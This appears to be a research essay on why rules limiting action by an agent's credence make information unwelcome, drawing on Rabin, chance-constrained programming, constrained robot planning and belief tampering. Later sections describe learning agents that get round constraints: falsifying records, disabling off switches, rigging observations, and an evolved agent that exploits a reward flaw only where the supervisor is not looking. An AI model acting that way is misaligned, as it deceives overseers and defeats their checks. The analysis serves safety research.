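The preference agent buys the conclusive test and acts almost twice as often as the rule agent, which chooses the weak one. For the rule agent, the conclusive test's only advantage is a better chance of being allowed to act, which is worth 0.12, less than the price. The preference agent gets the same 0.12 and also avoids expected harm of 0.12, so the test is worth its price. If the two tests cost the same, the rule agent would choose the conclusive one too.

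The rule agent still does more harm in this example, and Proposition 2 shows that, whatever the tests cost, the rule agent is at least as likely to do harm as the preference agent. The proof compares the agents' value formulas, which count benefits and costs in the same way, except that the preference agent's formula also subtracts harm. If the agents choose different tests, the rule agent's test must be at least as good in benefits minus costs. The preference agent would then choose the other test only if that test does no more harm, because harm is the only other thing that agent counts.

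### Why a wider choice of evidence can do harm

Proposition 4 compares having every honest test for free with having any other set of tests, at any prices. Free access to every honest test never increases the harm done by a preference agent, but it never reduces the rule agent's chance of acting or of doing harm.

Suppose both managers initially believe that a batch is contaminated with probability 0.4, and have only the earlier laboratory test, which misses one in ten contaminated batches. Both use the test and release the batch if the result is clear. They therefore release 52% of the time and do harm 4% of the time. If every test then becomes free, the manager who weighs the harm no longer does any. The manager under the rule switches to the test that misses three in eight contaminated batches, and her rate of harm rises from 4% to 15%.

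The proof follows from Proposition 1. With every test free, the preference agent does no harm, which no other arrangement can improve on. A rule agent that starts at or below the threshold acts whatever tests are available. If it starts above the threshold, the full range of tests gives it the highest possible chance of acting and, when it acts, the highest credence in harm that the rule permits. The probability of harm is the product of these two numbers, so it is also as high as possible.

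The proposition covers only the extreme case of complete freedom, and Rabin found no general definition of greater flexibility. A smaller increase in flexibility can reduce harm. If the managers already had the laboratory test and a conclusive test were the only addition, the manager under the rule would switch to the conclusive test. She could then release 60% of the time instead of 52%, and she would do no harm.

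Rabin also describes two mistakes an economist could make by treating rule agents as preference agents. One is to assume that people who behave well in laboratory experiments will behave as well elsewhere. Many experiments tell people plainly how their choices affect others, and the same people may behave worse when they can choose what to find out. The other is to see people ignore free information and conclude that it wouldn't change what they do. The manager who starts at 0.1 ignores a free test, but a bad result would make her hold the batch.

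### Rabin's remedies

Outsiders who know no more than the agent about the possible harm can still make information unavoidable, a remedy Rabin calls salience injection. In his formulas, this means making it worse for the agent to stay ignorant than to find out. If someone put a conclusive report in front of the manager who initially puts the probability of harm at 0.1, she would release 90% of batches instead of all of them, and her rate of harm would fall from 10% to zero. The manager who weighs the harm would have read the report anyway, and a manager with no moral limits would ignore it.

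Just making the report available would achieve nothing, because the manager under the rule would not read it. Rabin's examples include prominent, truthful statements on packaging about a product's social effects, and charity appeals that show a picture of a child. Donors may learn nothing new from the picture, but it makes them think about something they would otherwise avoid.

Another remedy is to limit the agent's discretion over evidence. Rabin calls this moral dogmatism and illustrates it with two religions that tell their followers when to give a dollar to a beggar. Half of beggars are deserving. Giving to a deserving one does good worth 4, giving to an undeserving one does harm of 1, and keeping the dollar is worth 1 to the follower. Both religions let a follower keep the dollar if her credence that the beggar is deserving is at most 0.4. The dogmatic religion makes her judge by one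 fixed and imperfect sign, while the liberal one lets her consider whatever evidence she likes.

Rabin concludes that the dogmatic religion does more good than the liberal one if its sign is right more than 64% of the time, and less good if it is right less often. This figure is wrong because he has the liberal follower keep the dollar 80% of the time, when the formula in Proposition 1 lets her keep it five times in six. The average benefit under the liberal religion is then 1.5, not 1.6, which is the same as if she gave to every beggar without looking. The dogmatic religion also achieves 1.5 if its sign is right 60% of the time or less, and more if the sign is right more often, so it never does worse than the liberal one.

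The equivalent for the manager is a company policy that requires the ordinary laboratory test and forbids any other. Over 100 batches starting at 0.4, the policy yields a net benefit of 32, compared with zero when she can choose any test. But the policy would be a mistake for the manager who weighs the harm, because she achieves a net benefit of 60 when she can choose any test.

The remaining remedy is to have people settle moral questions before they know which answer would benefit them, which Rabin calls moral priming. If someone is unlikely ever to face a decision, a little curiosity is enough to make her look for the honest answer. Once she has it, she may not be able to argue herself out of it. Rabin cites experiments by Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues in which people represented opposing sides in a simulated legal dispute. Disputes were far less costly when the participants read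 the case before learning which side they would represent.

Rabin extends the point to judges. Suppose, for example, that a shopkeeper has to decide whether a rival's failure to pay taxes was treason. He would profit from the rival's death, but he has evaded taxes too, and a harsh judgment would oblige him to start paying. He may therefore be too lenient. A judge needs to have no stake in either the reasoning or the verdict.

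### An agent that objects to its own choice of evidence

All these results assume that the rule agent doesn't object to how it selects evidence, either because it is unaware of it or because it doesn't mind. Rabin is uncomfortable assuming that a person knows she is doing this and has no qualms. He thinks people usually manage not to notice. The assumption is easier to accept when the rule comes from outside, since a firm that dislikes a safety law can order a convenient test without deceiving itself.

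Rabin examines how much depends on this premise by defining an agent that follows a "Golden Moral Rule". It may act only if its credence in harm is at or below the threshold and it has gathered the evidence that a preference agent would have gathered. A manager who follows this rule and starts with a credence of 0.1 can't release the batch untested, because a preference agent would have used the free conclusive test. If she starts at 0.4, she can't rely on the test that passes 75% of batches, even though a pass would lower her credence to 0.2.

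Rabin proves that the agent under the Golden Moral Rule gathers the same evidence as the preference agent and acts the same way. If it chose any other test, the rule would forbid it to act afterwards, so it would get nothing and might have to pay for the test. The required test never leaves it worse off than that, because the preference agent finds this test worthwhile even after subtracting the harm, which the agent under the rule doesn't subtract.

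Rabin calls this construction tautological because the rule requires whatever evidence a preference agent would want. It still shows that a successful rule must limit the agent's credence and also govern how the agent arrived at it. Someone also has to work out what evidence a preference agent would have gathered, which means weighing the harm after all.

Many real standards fall between the two rules. In an earlier draft, Rabin modelled an agent that feels obliged to look at information it knows is available, but not to find out whether such information exists. The law has similar gaps. A company is negligent if it deliberately avoids available evidence that its product is dangerous. According to a source Rabin cites, though, American employers had to report known hazards to the workplace safety regulator but did not have to test every potentially harmful chemical their workers handled.

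Experiments suggest that people differ in whether they want this protection against themselves. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, let more than 9,000 participants choose between situations that made self-serving beliefs easier or harder to form. About 30% preferred the harder situation, and over 40% preferred the easier one, even at a cost. Many people therefore seem less troubled by manipulating their own beliefs than Rabin supposed, although the experiments concern distorted beliefs, which Rabin's agents don't have.

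### Norms about facts and norms about beliefs

Spiekermann and Weiss (2016), in *Objective and subjective compliance*, trace the problem to how people interpret a norm. An objective complier wants to do what the norm requires given the facts, while a subjective complier wants to do what it requires given her beliefs. The two behave alike when they know the facts. When they don't, the objective complier wants all the free information she can get, because any of it may help her do the right thing. The subjective complier wants only information she expects to make the norm less demanding.

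In their example, an employer owes a departing employee a larger bonus if he performed well. She can ask two honest clients for a reference. One is the employee's friend, who replies only if he has something good to report, and the other is his enemy, who replies only if he has something bad to report. Suppose good and bad performance are equally likely, and each client replies half the time when he has something to report. The norm requires a bonus of 10 if she knows the performance was good, 5 if she knows it was bad, and 7.5 if she is unsure.

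| Whom she asks | Average bonus she owes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 7.5 |
| The friend | 8.125 |
| The enemy | 6.875 |
| Both | 7.5 |

She does best by asking only the enemy. If he replies, she owes 5. If he doesn't, her credence that the employee did well should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, but she still owes only 7.5 because the norm treats all uncertainty alike. Spiekermann and Weiss call such a norm coarse-grained.

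Under a norm that changed in proportion to her credence, the enemy's silence would raise the bonus to about 8.33, but the average bonus would stay at 7.5. Asking would then add risk with no average gain, so in the model she would ask neither client. Such a norm removes the bias, but it also removes her reason to find out anything.

Spiekermann and Weiss present their account as an alternative to Rabin's. Their subjective complier can violate the norm if she accepts some discomfort, whereas Rabin's rule agent can't act at all above the threshold. But the mechanism is similar, because Rabin's rule is also coarse-grained. It treats a credence of 0.2 like a credence of 0, and the manager exploits this by choosing a test that moves her credence only as far as 0.2.

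Their account also explains why people sometimes look for information and sometimes avoid it. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, 74% of participants chose an equal split of 5 each over taking 6 and leaving the other person with 1. When participants didn't know whether taking the 6 would hurt the other person, but could click a button to find out, almost half didn't click. Of those who didn't, 86% took the 6. If the norm demands a sacrifice only when harm is nearly certain, they were already free to take the money, like the manager who starts at 0.1, and could only lose by looking. Under a different norm, they might have had a reason to look.

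Spiekermann and Weiss tested this with 48 people who each had up to 20 euros to divide with someone else, who had done either well or badly in a quiz. Participants first committed to an amount for each case, and if they remained unsure which applied, they would pay the average of the two. They then learned that they could open an envelope that might reveal a good performance, one that might reveal a bad performance, both, or neither. Of the 30 analysed participants who had promised more to a good performer, 43% opened only the envelope that might reveal a bad performance, which could save them money. About a third as many opened only the other one, and 30% opened both. Among those who had promised the same amount in either case, opening both was the most common choice.

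The experiment shows that many people select evidence when a fixed rule sets a payment according to what they know. It doesn't show how common such rules are outside the laboratory, because the experimenters imposed the payment that applied when participants were uncertain. It also can't show whether participants felt bound by a norm when they opened the envelopes, since they could no longer change the amounts. They had treated the norm as flexible when they set those amounts, promising an average of 3.7 euros to poor performers and 6.6 to good ones, while the most common answers in a separate survey about the right amounts were 5 and 10.

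The remedies Spiekermann and Weiss suggest are norms about gathering information, which resemble the Golden Moral Rule, and norms that demand more under uncertainty. A norm of the second kind could forbid a selfish act that may do harm until there is strong evidence that it is safe. They argue that people would then have no reason to select evidence in a biased way, because more information could only make the norm less demanding.

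That is true of the two envelopes, but not of an agent that can choose any test. If the manager's threshold fell from 0.2 to 0.01, she would still choose a test that lowered her credence only as far as the rule required, but she would do much less harm. Starting from 0.4, she would release about 61% of the time instead of 75%, and do harm 0.6% of the time instead of 15%. Starting from 0.1, she would now have to test, and her rate of harm would fall from 10% to 0.9%. If no test were available, however, the stricter rule would require her to hold every batch at a credence of 0.1, although release would be worth 0.5 on average even after counting the harm.

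## Limits on risk that make information unwelcome

Operations researchers have studied rules like the manager's since the 1950s and call the method chance-constrained programming. The planner looks for the decision with the best expected result among those that keep the probability of breaking some limit below a set level.

Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, trace the method to a plan for making, storing and distributing heating oil at Standard Oil of New Jersey. The researchers first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, but the solution guarded against an opponent that foresees the company's plan and wants it to fail, which is a poor description of weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand. It had already fallen short on several occasions, though, and a bad enough winter could always defeat it.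 The researchers therefore rewrote the policy as a rule that had to hold almost all the time:

P(supply covers demand) ≥ α.

Suppose α is 0.95, and a winter's demand is 100 units with probability 0.96 and 200 units with probability 0.04. The company can make 100 units, because that is enough in 96% of winters.

Now suppose the company gets a perfect forecast and must meet demand with probability 0.95 given what it then knows. It must make 200 units in a cold winter, so its average output rises from 100 to 104. If the company counts only its production costs, the forecast makes it worse off.

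### Blau's dilemma

Decision analysts put a price on evidence by comparing the best average payoff with and without it. The difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) if the evidence settles everything, and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) if it settles only part. For an ordinary decision-maker, neither is negative and EVPI is at least as large as EVSI. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of a chance-constrained problem in which

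0 > EVSI > EVPI.

Both kinds of information had negative value, and perfect information was the worse of the two.

The manager's rule produces the same pattern if her credence that a batch is contaminated starts at 0.1 and she may not release it when that credence is above 0.2. With no test, she always releases, which is worth 1. A perfect test finds contamination one time in ten, so she releases 90% of the time and EVPI is −0.1. Out of 1,000 batches, a weaker test might flag 25 of the 100 contaminated ones and 25 of the 900 clean ones. A flag comes up one time in twenty and raises her credence to 0.5, so she can't release the batch. Without a flag, her credence falls to about 0.08 and she releases it. She therefore releases 95% of the time, and EVSI is −0.05.

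Good's theorem fails here because the rule doesn't let the manager ignore a flag. She would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid receiving a perfect report.

*A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Charnes and Cooper, 1975) divides the dilemma into two parts: perfect information is worth less than sample information, and both have negative value. The manager's case shows that either can occur without the other.

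| Starting credence | Test | Value to the manager who weighs harm | Value to the manager under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Weaker test, described above | 0.075 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | Perfect test | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | Flags every contaminated batch and a third of clean ones | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | Perfect test | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | Passes every clean batch and three in eight contaminated ones | 0 | 0.75 |

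The test with many false alarms is much worse for her than a perfect one, because in 40% of cases it raises her credence to 0.25, just enough to stop her. If her credence starts at 0.4, she can't release without a test, so information can only help her, but she prefers an imperfect test to a perfect one.

### Constraint or valuation?

Blau drew wider conclusions about Bayesian and classical statistics, but Charnes and Cooper complained that he had only sketched them. The narrower question was whether the fault lay in the constraint or in how Blau had valued the information.

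One way to defend chance constraints is to find an ordinary decision problem with the same solution. In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) considered a planner who doesn't know the exact probability distribution but can observe a random sample from it. He derived formulas for the value of the sample, both for models in which the planner can correct a shortfall later at a cost and for chance-constrained models. He gave the chance-constrained planner a utility function, under which information did not have negative expected value.

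LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that the problem with the utility function is not equivalent to the original one. The good behaviour of the utility-function problem therefore doesn't refute Blau's example. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

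LaValle's objection holds for the two managers. They make the same choice at every fixed credence, yet at a credence of 0.1 the table shows opposite verdicts for them on the same three tests.

Whether Blau's figures are an accounting error depends on why the limit exists. The heating-oil company presumably adopted its rule because shortages hurt its customers. With a perfect forecast, it spends 4% more but never leaves a customer without oil, so a calculation that counts only the spending omits the benefit and wrongly gives the forecast a negative value. If the agent doesn't care about the harm and obeys the limit only because it must, the calculation omits nothing, and the information does make the agent worse off.

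Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, made a broader criticism of chance constraints. They compared them with models that include the cost of later corrections, and argued that two formulations can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent. They found little evidence that users of chance constraints took the necessary care, and called the technique seriously deficient for modelling. Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, replied that their critics had wrongly analysed a simple, artificial example and then used it to condemn the whole method.

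### A limit on the whole plan

Charnes and colleagues had already described two ways to read a chance constraint when the planner learns something before its last decision. A conditional constraint applies to the probability given what the planner has learned, so it is a prohibition judged at the time of action, like the manager's rule. A total constraint is judged at the time of planning and applies to the probability over everything that might happen, including what the planner might learn.

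The total version seems to fix the problem easily. Suppose the manager must choose a plan whose overall chance of releasing a contaminated batch is at most 0.2, judged by her credence before any test. If a test is available, she can still follow any plan she could have followed without it, because she can plan to ignore the result. Ignoring the result also does not change the plan's chance of harm, since her later credences average out to her present one. A free test can therefore never make her worse off.

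The trouble is what she may do with the result. The table gives her best plan under each kind of limit, per 100 batches.

| Starting credence and test | Released under a limit on each release | Contaminated among them | Released under a limit on the whole plan | Contaminated among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, no test | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1, weaker test | 95 | 7.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1, perfect test | 90 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
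| 0.4, no test | 0 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.4, perfect test | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

(At 0.4 with no test, the limit on the whole plan lets her toss a coin for each batch. With a perfect test, she releases all the clean batches and tosses a coin for each contaminated one.)

At a starting credence of 0.1, a perfect test identifies ten contaminated batches in a hundred, and she releases all ten. At 0.4, it identifies forty, and she releases twenty. She knows that each of these batches is contaminated when she releases it, but the plan stays within its limit because, before the test, the chance that she would release a contaminated batch was low enough.

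The limit on the whole plan also adds no safety. The original rule already keeps the overall chance of harm at or below 0.2, because no single release may carry more risk than that. Every plan the original rule permits would also meet the overall limit, and the original rule forbids some of the worst plans that the overall limit allows.

Under a stricter overall limit, the manager knowingly releases fewer contaminated batches, but she still releases some. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and her starting credence that a batch is contaminated is 0.1. Without a test, she can release half the batches by coin toss, so that 5% of all batches are both contaminated and released. With a perfect test, she releases the 90% that are clean, plus the 5% the limit allows from those she knows are contaminated. Only a limit of zero would prevent this, and it would also forbid her from releasing any batch she wasn't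 certain was clean.

These figures give another reason why a utility function can't replace the constraint. For the manager to be willing to toss a coin over whether to release an untested batch, the penalty for each contaminated release would have to be 10, since 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. If she knew the batch was contaminated, the penalty would have to be 1. Because the penalty that imitates the limit changes with her information, no fixed penalty can measure what that information is worth to her.

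### The rover that drives onto the rocks

Planners for robots have the same problem. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B is certain to be smooth. The rover's expected damage must not exceed 5 units, and its sensor reads the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

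If the sensor reports rocks, the rover's credence that tunnel A is rocky rises to 0.8 and its expected damage there rises to 8. If the sensor reports smooth ground, the expected damage is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a plan to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor reports has an expected damage of exactly 5, which meets the limit. Under this plan, the rover drives into a tunnel it believes is rocky in half of all runs, even though a smooth one is available. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction.

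They also work out a simplified version with its own rewards and costs, in which a plan of this kind earns 12 and the best alternative, choosing B at the outset, earns 10. A rover that starts the plan worth 12 but reapplies the limit at each step will abandon it when the sensor reports rocks. In simulation that rover averaged only about 6, less than it would have earned by choosing B at the outset, because it started a plan that it would not follow through.

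Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit at every belief the agent might reach. If *W* is the expected damage so far, *V* the expected damage still to come and *c* the original limit, then at every point

W + V ≤ c.

(With discounting, damage at later steps counts for less.) The best plan in the simplified version then earns 10, and the agent has no reason to depart from it later. The stronger limit lowers reward more on some tasks than on others. On a task in which a robot collects rock samples, an earlier algorithm with the limit only at the start earned 11.98 and broke the stronger limit in 41% of runs, while the paper's algorithm earned 11.77 and never broke it. On a larger tunnel problem, the earlier algorithm earned 1.61 and the paper's earned 1.03.

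For a single batch, though, this remedy is the same as the manager's original rule. The rule forbids releasing the batch at a credence of 0.5, because the expected harm is 0.5 batches and the limit is 0.2, so she again has a reason to avoid the test. Limiting the risk of the whole plan makes information harmless to the agent but lets it act against what it learns, while applying the limit at each belief prevents such actions but makes some information unwelcome.

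### Constraints on the beliefs themselves

Zhitnikov and Indelman object to a limit set only at the start because it averages over all the robot's possible paths, so a slight risk in every future can count the same as near-certain harm in a few. Their own rule requires a probability of at least 1 − ε that the robot's credence that it is safe never falls below δ. If ε is 0, the planner can discard an action as soon as it finds one possible next belief in which that credence is below δ, which makes planning faster.

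This rule is sensitive to differences that are lost in the average, but it too can penalise gathering information. Suppose a robot must cross a narrow passage, with a credence of 0.9 that it is clear of the walls, and that δ is 0.8 and ε is 0.05. If it crosses with its sensor off, its credence stays at 0.9 and the plan passes. With a weak sensor that lowers its credence to 0.5 one time in twenty, 95% of the possible belief sequences are acceptable, and the plan just passes. With a perfect sensor, its credence drops to 0 one time in ten, so only 90% are acceptable and the plan fails. If the robot can't change course in the passage, the chance of touching a wall is 10% in all three cases. The manager's rule forbids an act after bad news, whereas here the bad news itself breaks the rule.

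A constraint on beliefs can instead require the agent to learn. In *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints* (2023), Zhitnikov and Indelman let a robot consider only plans whose total information gain exceeds a set amount with a set probability. The intended use is a robot that maps an unfamiliar place while working out its own position. If no plan meets the constraint, the robot has a reason to stop exploring, and when to stop is still an open problem in that field. Zhitnikov and Indelman prefer this constraint to one on the average gain, because an average doesn't show how often a plan would yield too little information.

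Such a requirement could overcome the manager's reluctance. At a credence of 0.1, her uncertainty, measured by entropy, is about 0.47 bits. Suppose she may release a batch only after a test that has at least a 0.95 probability of removing at least 0.4 bits. A perfect test always removes all 0.47 bits. The weaker test removes only about 0.07 bits when it comes back clear, and when it flags the batch, she is less certain than before. She therefore has to use the perfect test, and her rate of harm falls from 10% to zero.

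The same requirement is less effective at a credence of 0.4, where her uncertainty is about 0.97 bits. She could then choose a test whose favourable result lowers her credence to about 0.13 and whose unfavourable result makes her certain of contamination. Both results remove at least 0.4 bits. She would release about 69% of the time and do harm about 9% of the time. Because the requirement restricts only the amount of information, she can still choose how the test is slanted, and a robot with many uncertainties might meet the requirement without learning about the danger at all. Rabin's Golden Moral Rule avoids this by specifying the evidence the agent must gather.

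### Whether the agent may ignore what it hears

Information can also be unwelcome to an agent that has no prohibition, if its credences aren't exact. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) studies a decision-maker whose evidence supports a set of probability distributions. One cautious way to choose is to find each plan's lowest expected payoff across the set, then pick the plan whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

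Iskandar proves that information never has negative value for this agent if its available plans include every plan that ignores the signal. Without those plans, the value can be negative. In his example, the agent sees a signal that is 0 or 1, while a second fact, also 0 or 1, stays hidden. Acting yields 1 if the two match and −1 if they differ, and abstaining yields 0. One distribution in the set makes them always match, and another makes them always differ. With no signal, the agent abstains and gets 0. If it must act on one value of the signal and abstain on the other, it acts half the time and in the worst case loses 1 each time it acts, so the signal is worth −1/2. If the agent may ignore the signal, it always abstains and the signal is worth 0.

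The manager has exact credences, but Iskandar's condition explains when she fears a test. His proof requires every act available before the signal to remain available whatever the signal is. At a credence of 0.4, her only option is to hold the batch, and her rule never forbids holding, so a test can't hurt her. At 0.1, her best plan is to release the batch whatever the report says, and any test that might raise her credence above 0.2 rules out that plan.

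Iskandar judges each plan as a whole, before the signal arrives, and notes that the corresponding problem for a sequence of decisions appears in earlier work by Bradley and Steele. An agent that reconsiders after seeing the signal gains little from being free to ignore it. Suppose such an agent, with the same set of distributions, is offered a bet that wins 3 if the hidden fact is 1 and loses 2 if it is 0. Every distribution in the set makes the two values equally likely, so the bet is worth 0.5 under all of them and the agent accepts. If it sees the signal first, the hidden fact is certain to match the signal under one distribution and certain to differ under another. Whichever signal it sees, the worst case is then a sure loss of 2, so it turns the bet down. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.5 beforehand not to see the signal, even though nothing forbids it to bet.

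## Which results carry over to a prohibition

An agent that would rather not see a signal may also want to get rid of one it has already seen. Suppose the manager's credence of 0.4 that a batch is contaminated comes from an inspection record. Tonight she can replace the record with a false one and arrange to forget doing so, and her credence will then be 0.05 when she decides about the batch tomorrow. The false record doesn't change the goods, so if she releases the batch, the chance of harm is still 40%.

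### Four managers and a false record

Whether the manager gains depends on what she wants and what limits her. In the table, release is worth 1, holding the batch is worth 0, a contaminated release does harm of 5, and any limit on risk is 0.2. The reasoning for the managers who count harm comes from Everitt and colleagues, whose designs don't include prohibitions. The rows with bans extend the arithmetic to prohibitions.

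| What the manager goes by | Value of altering the record and releasing | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Real benefit and harm, by her present beliefs | 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1 | leaves the record alone and holds |
| Benefit and harm as she will see them tomorrow | 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75 | alters the record and releases |
| Benefit alone, with a ban on releasing if her credence is above 0.2 when she acts | 1 | alters the record and releases |
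| Benefit alone, with a ban on any plan whose chance of harm is above 0.2 by her present beliefs | 1, but the plan's chance of harm is 0.4 | may not adopt the plan |

Two of these managers alter the record, and both then do harm 40% of the time. The manager who goes by tomorrow's view gains by lowering her credence even when it is already low. She would rather believe 0 than 0.05, and she would alter the record even at a starting credence of 0.1, because her payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The manager under the ban on releasing only needs a credence low enough to permit release. Lowering it to 0.2 would serve her as well as lowering it to 0, and if it started at 0.1 she would have no reason to alter the record.

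She also judges her plan by her present beliefs, which was supposed to remove the reason to tamper with beliefs. It worked for the diamond robot because rewriting the robot's memory did nothing to the diamond. But rewriting the manager's record gets the batch released, which is a change in the world that she wants.

Honest tests would sometimes get her permission too, as Rabin proved. Conservation of expected evidence limits how often they can do this, but not how often a false record can.

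| Starting credence | Releases with the best honest test | Does harm | Releases with a false record | Does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 15% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 5% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The more certain she is that the batch is contaminated, the less she can gain from honest evidence and the more she gains from a false record.

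### What a limit on the plan has to measure

A limit on the whole plan removes her reason to alter the record. She may still release half of all untested batches by coin toss, but she doesn't need a false record to do that. For any plan that includes a false record, another plan releases the same batches with the same chance of harm and leaves the record alone.

This assumes that she will carry out tonight's plan tomorrow. If she instead makes a new plan tomorrow, starting from a credence of 0.05, tomorrow's limit will allow her to release the batch. Tonight's limit prevents this only if tonight's calculation accounts for what she will do once she has the false belief.

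A limit that covers several steps also requires keeping track of how much of it has been used. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) considers an example by Haviv in which the best plan from the starting point is no longer best at a later one. It resolves the difficulty by tracking how much of the constraint's slack the agent has used. Similarly, after each act by their rover, Ho and colleagues calculate the expected damage using the belief the rover held when it acted, and subtract it from the rover's remaining allowance.

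The rover can be wrong about both its remaining allowance and the chance of rocks. If it has used 4 of its 5 units and loses the record, it will think it has 5 left. It can't plan to erase the record and then use 5 more, because its present tally would put the total at 9, but a memory fault would have the same effect. A rover that wrongly put the chance of rocks at 5% would subtract only 0.5 for a trip when it should have subtracted 8.

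The limit must also apply to harm rather than to future beliefs. Zhitnikov and Indelman's constraint applies to a robot's future beliefs, and their robot always updates its beliefs honestly. If it could rewrite them instead, a plan to rewrite its memory and then enter a dangerous passage would satisfy the constraint, because in every possible future the robot would be confident that it was safe. Tampering would work even though the robot judged the plan in advance.

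### A later self that can't choose freely

In a causal influence diagram, the manager's plan follows a single path from the decision to alter the record, through the record and tomorrow's decision about the batch, to her utility. She gains by making the record useless, whereas the information rule implies that she can gain from influencing such a record only by making it more informative.

The rule assumes that the later self can choose any act and picks the best one for the same goal, so a better-informed self does at least as well as a worse-informed one. The ban stops tomorrow's manager from choosing the best act. After reading a true record, she must hold the batch, which is worth 0, although releasing it would be worth 1. A record that produced a credence of 0.05 for every batch would give her no information about any of them, but it would raise her payoff from 0 to 1 because she could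 then release the batch.

The diagram can represent this by giving the ban its own node. The manager then decides only whether to try to release the batch, and the ban's node, which depends on the record, determines whether the release goes ahead. This adds a path from the record through that node to her utility that doesn't pass through any later decision. The information rule no longer applies, and the path rule allows for an incentive to tamper.

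We can also draw the situation with tomorrow's manager as a separate agent with a different goal, as Everitt and colleagues do when an agent's reward function may change. Tonight's manager wants the batch released, while tomorrow's acts as though releasing it at a credence of 0.4 were worse than holding it. The arithmetic shows that tonight's manager gains by tampering, which neither diagram proves.

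A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its predictive model, as long as the model affects the world only through the agent's choices. This result no longer applies if a ban depends on the agent's credence, because the model then also determines which choices the agent has.

### Learners that ignore a ban, and learners that get round it

Some learning methods produce agents that don't try to get round a constraint. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen action may differ from the one that takes place. A simple case is a ban, which removes the forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the others to sum to 1.

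Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of getting round such a constraint. An agent has an adversarial state incentive if it gains by moving the world into a state where the constraint is looser, for example by disabling its off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it gains by making its present behaviour look acceptable to whatever applies the constraint. Which of these incentives an agent has depends on how its learning algorithm values actions:

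- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. They aim for the best policy given the constraint, so they can have both incentives.
- Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action, even if the constraint would block that next action. It learns the policy that would be best without the constraint, and has neither incentive.
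- Sarsa values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the next action under its current policy. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the next action the policy would choose, and ends up like Q-learning. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action that really takes place, so it takes account of later constraints but ignores the one on its current action. It has only the state incentive.

In one experiment, an agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it was randomly given the opposite of its choice. Doing the task properly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent reached reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor made the agent abort, with a penalty of 3. The averages in the table follow from these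 figures.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, but has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | does the task properly | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that did the task properly everywhere would have averaged 1.8. The evolved agent did better by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the worst scores are arguably preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

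The constraints in these results depend on the agent's state or policy. Since the state can include the agent's memory, the reasoning extends to a ban that depends on belief, provided something outside the learner enforces the ban. Suppose a learner can alter the record tonight and try to release the batch tomorrow. Evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa would learn to alter the record because they take account of tomorrow's ban. Q-learning would calculate the value of releasing the batch as if the release would succeed either way, so it would leave the record alone if altering it reduced its reward even slightly. It would then try to release the batch and fail.

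However, the theorem about Q-learning assumes that the learner actually carries out every action infinitely often in every state. A ban that always works prevents this. The learner never gets to release a batch at a high credence, so its estimate of what that is worth never changes. If the estimate starts at 0, the learner will find that a true record leads to no reward and a false one to a reward of 1, so it will alter the record. Q-learning's indifference to the ban therefore depends on the forbidden act sometimes going ahead during training, perhaps in a simulation where it does no harm.

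The indifference also has a drawback. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent could drink whisky, which made many of its later actions random. The algorithms that left an off switch alone also drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. By the same reasoning, a learner that ignored how its memory affects its permissions might also fail to protect its memory from damage.

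### Rules that read observations

The delusion box matters if the prohibition depends on observations instead of beliefs. Suppose the manager may not release a batch that the laboratory flags. If she leaves the sampling line alone, she releases 52% of batches and does harm 4% of the time. If she rigs the line, she releases every batch and does harm 40% of the time. She remembers rigging it, so her credence is still 0.4, but the prohibition doesn't depend on it.

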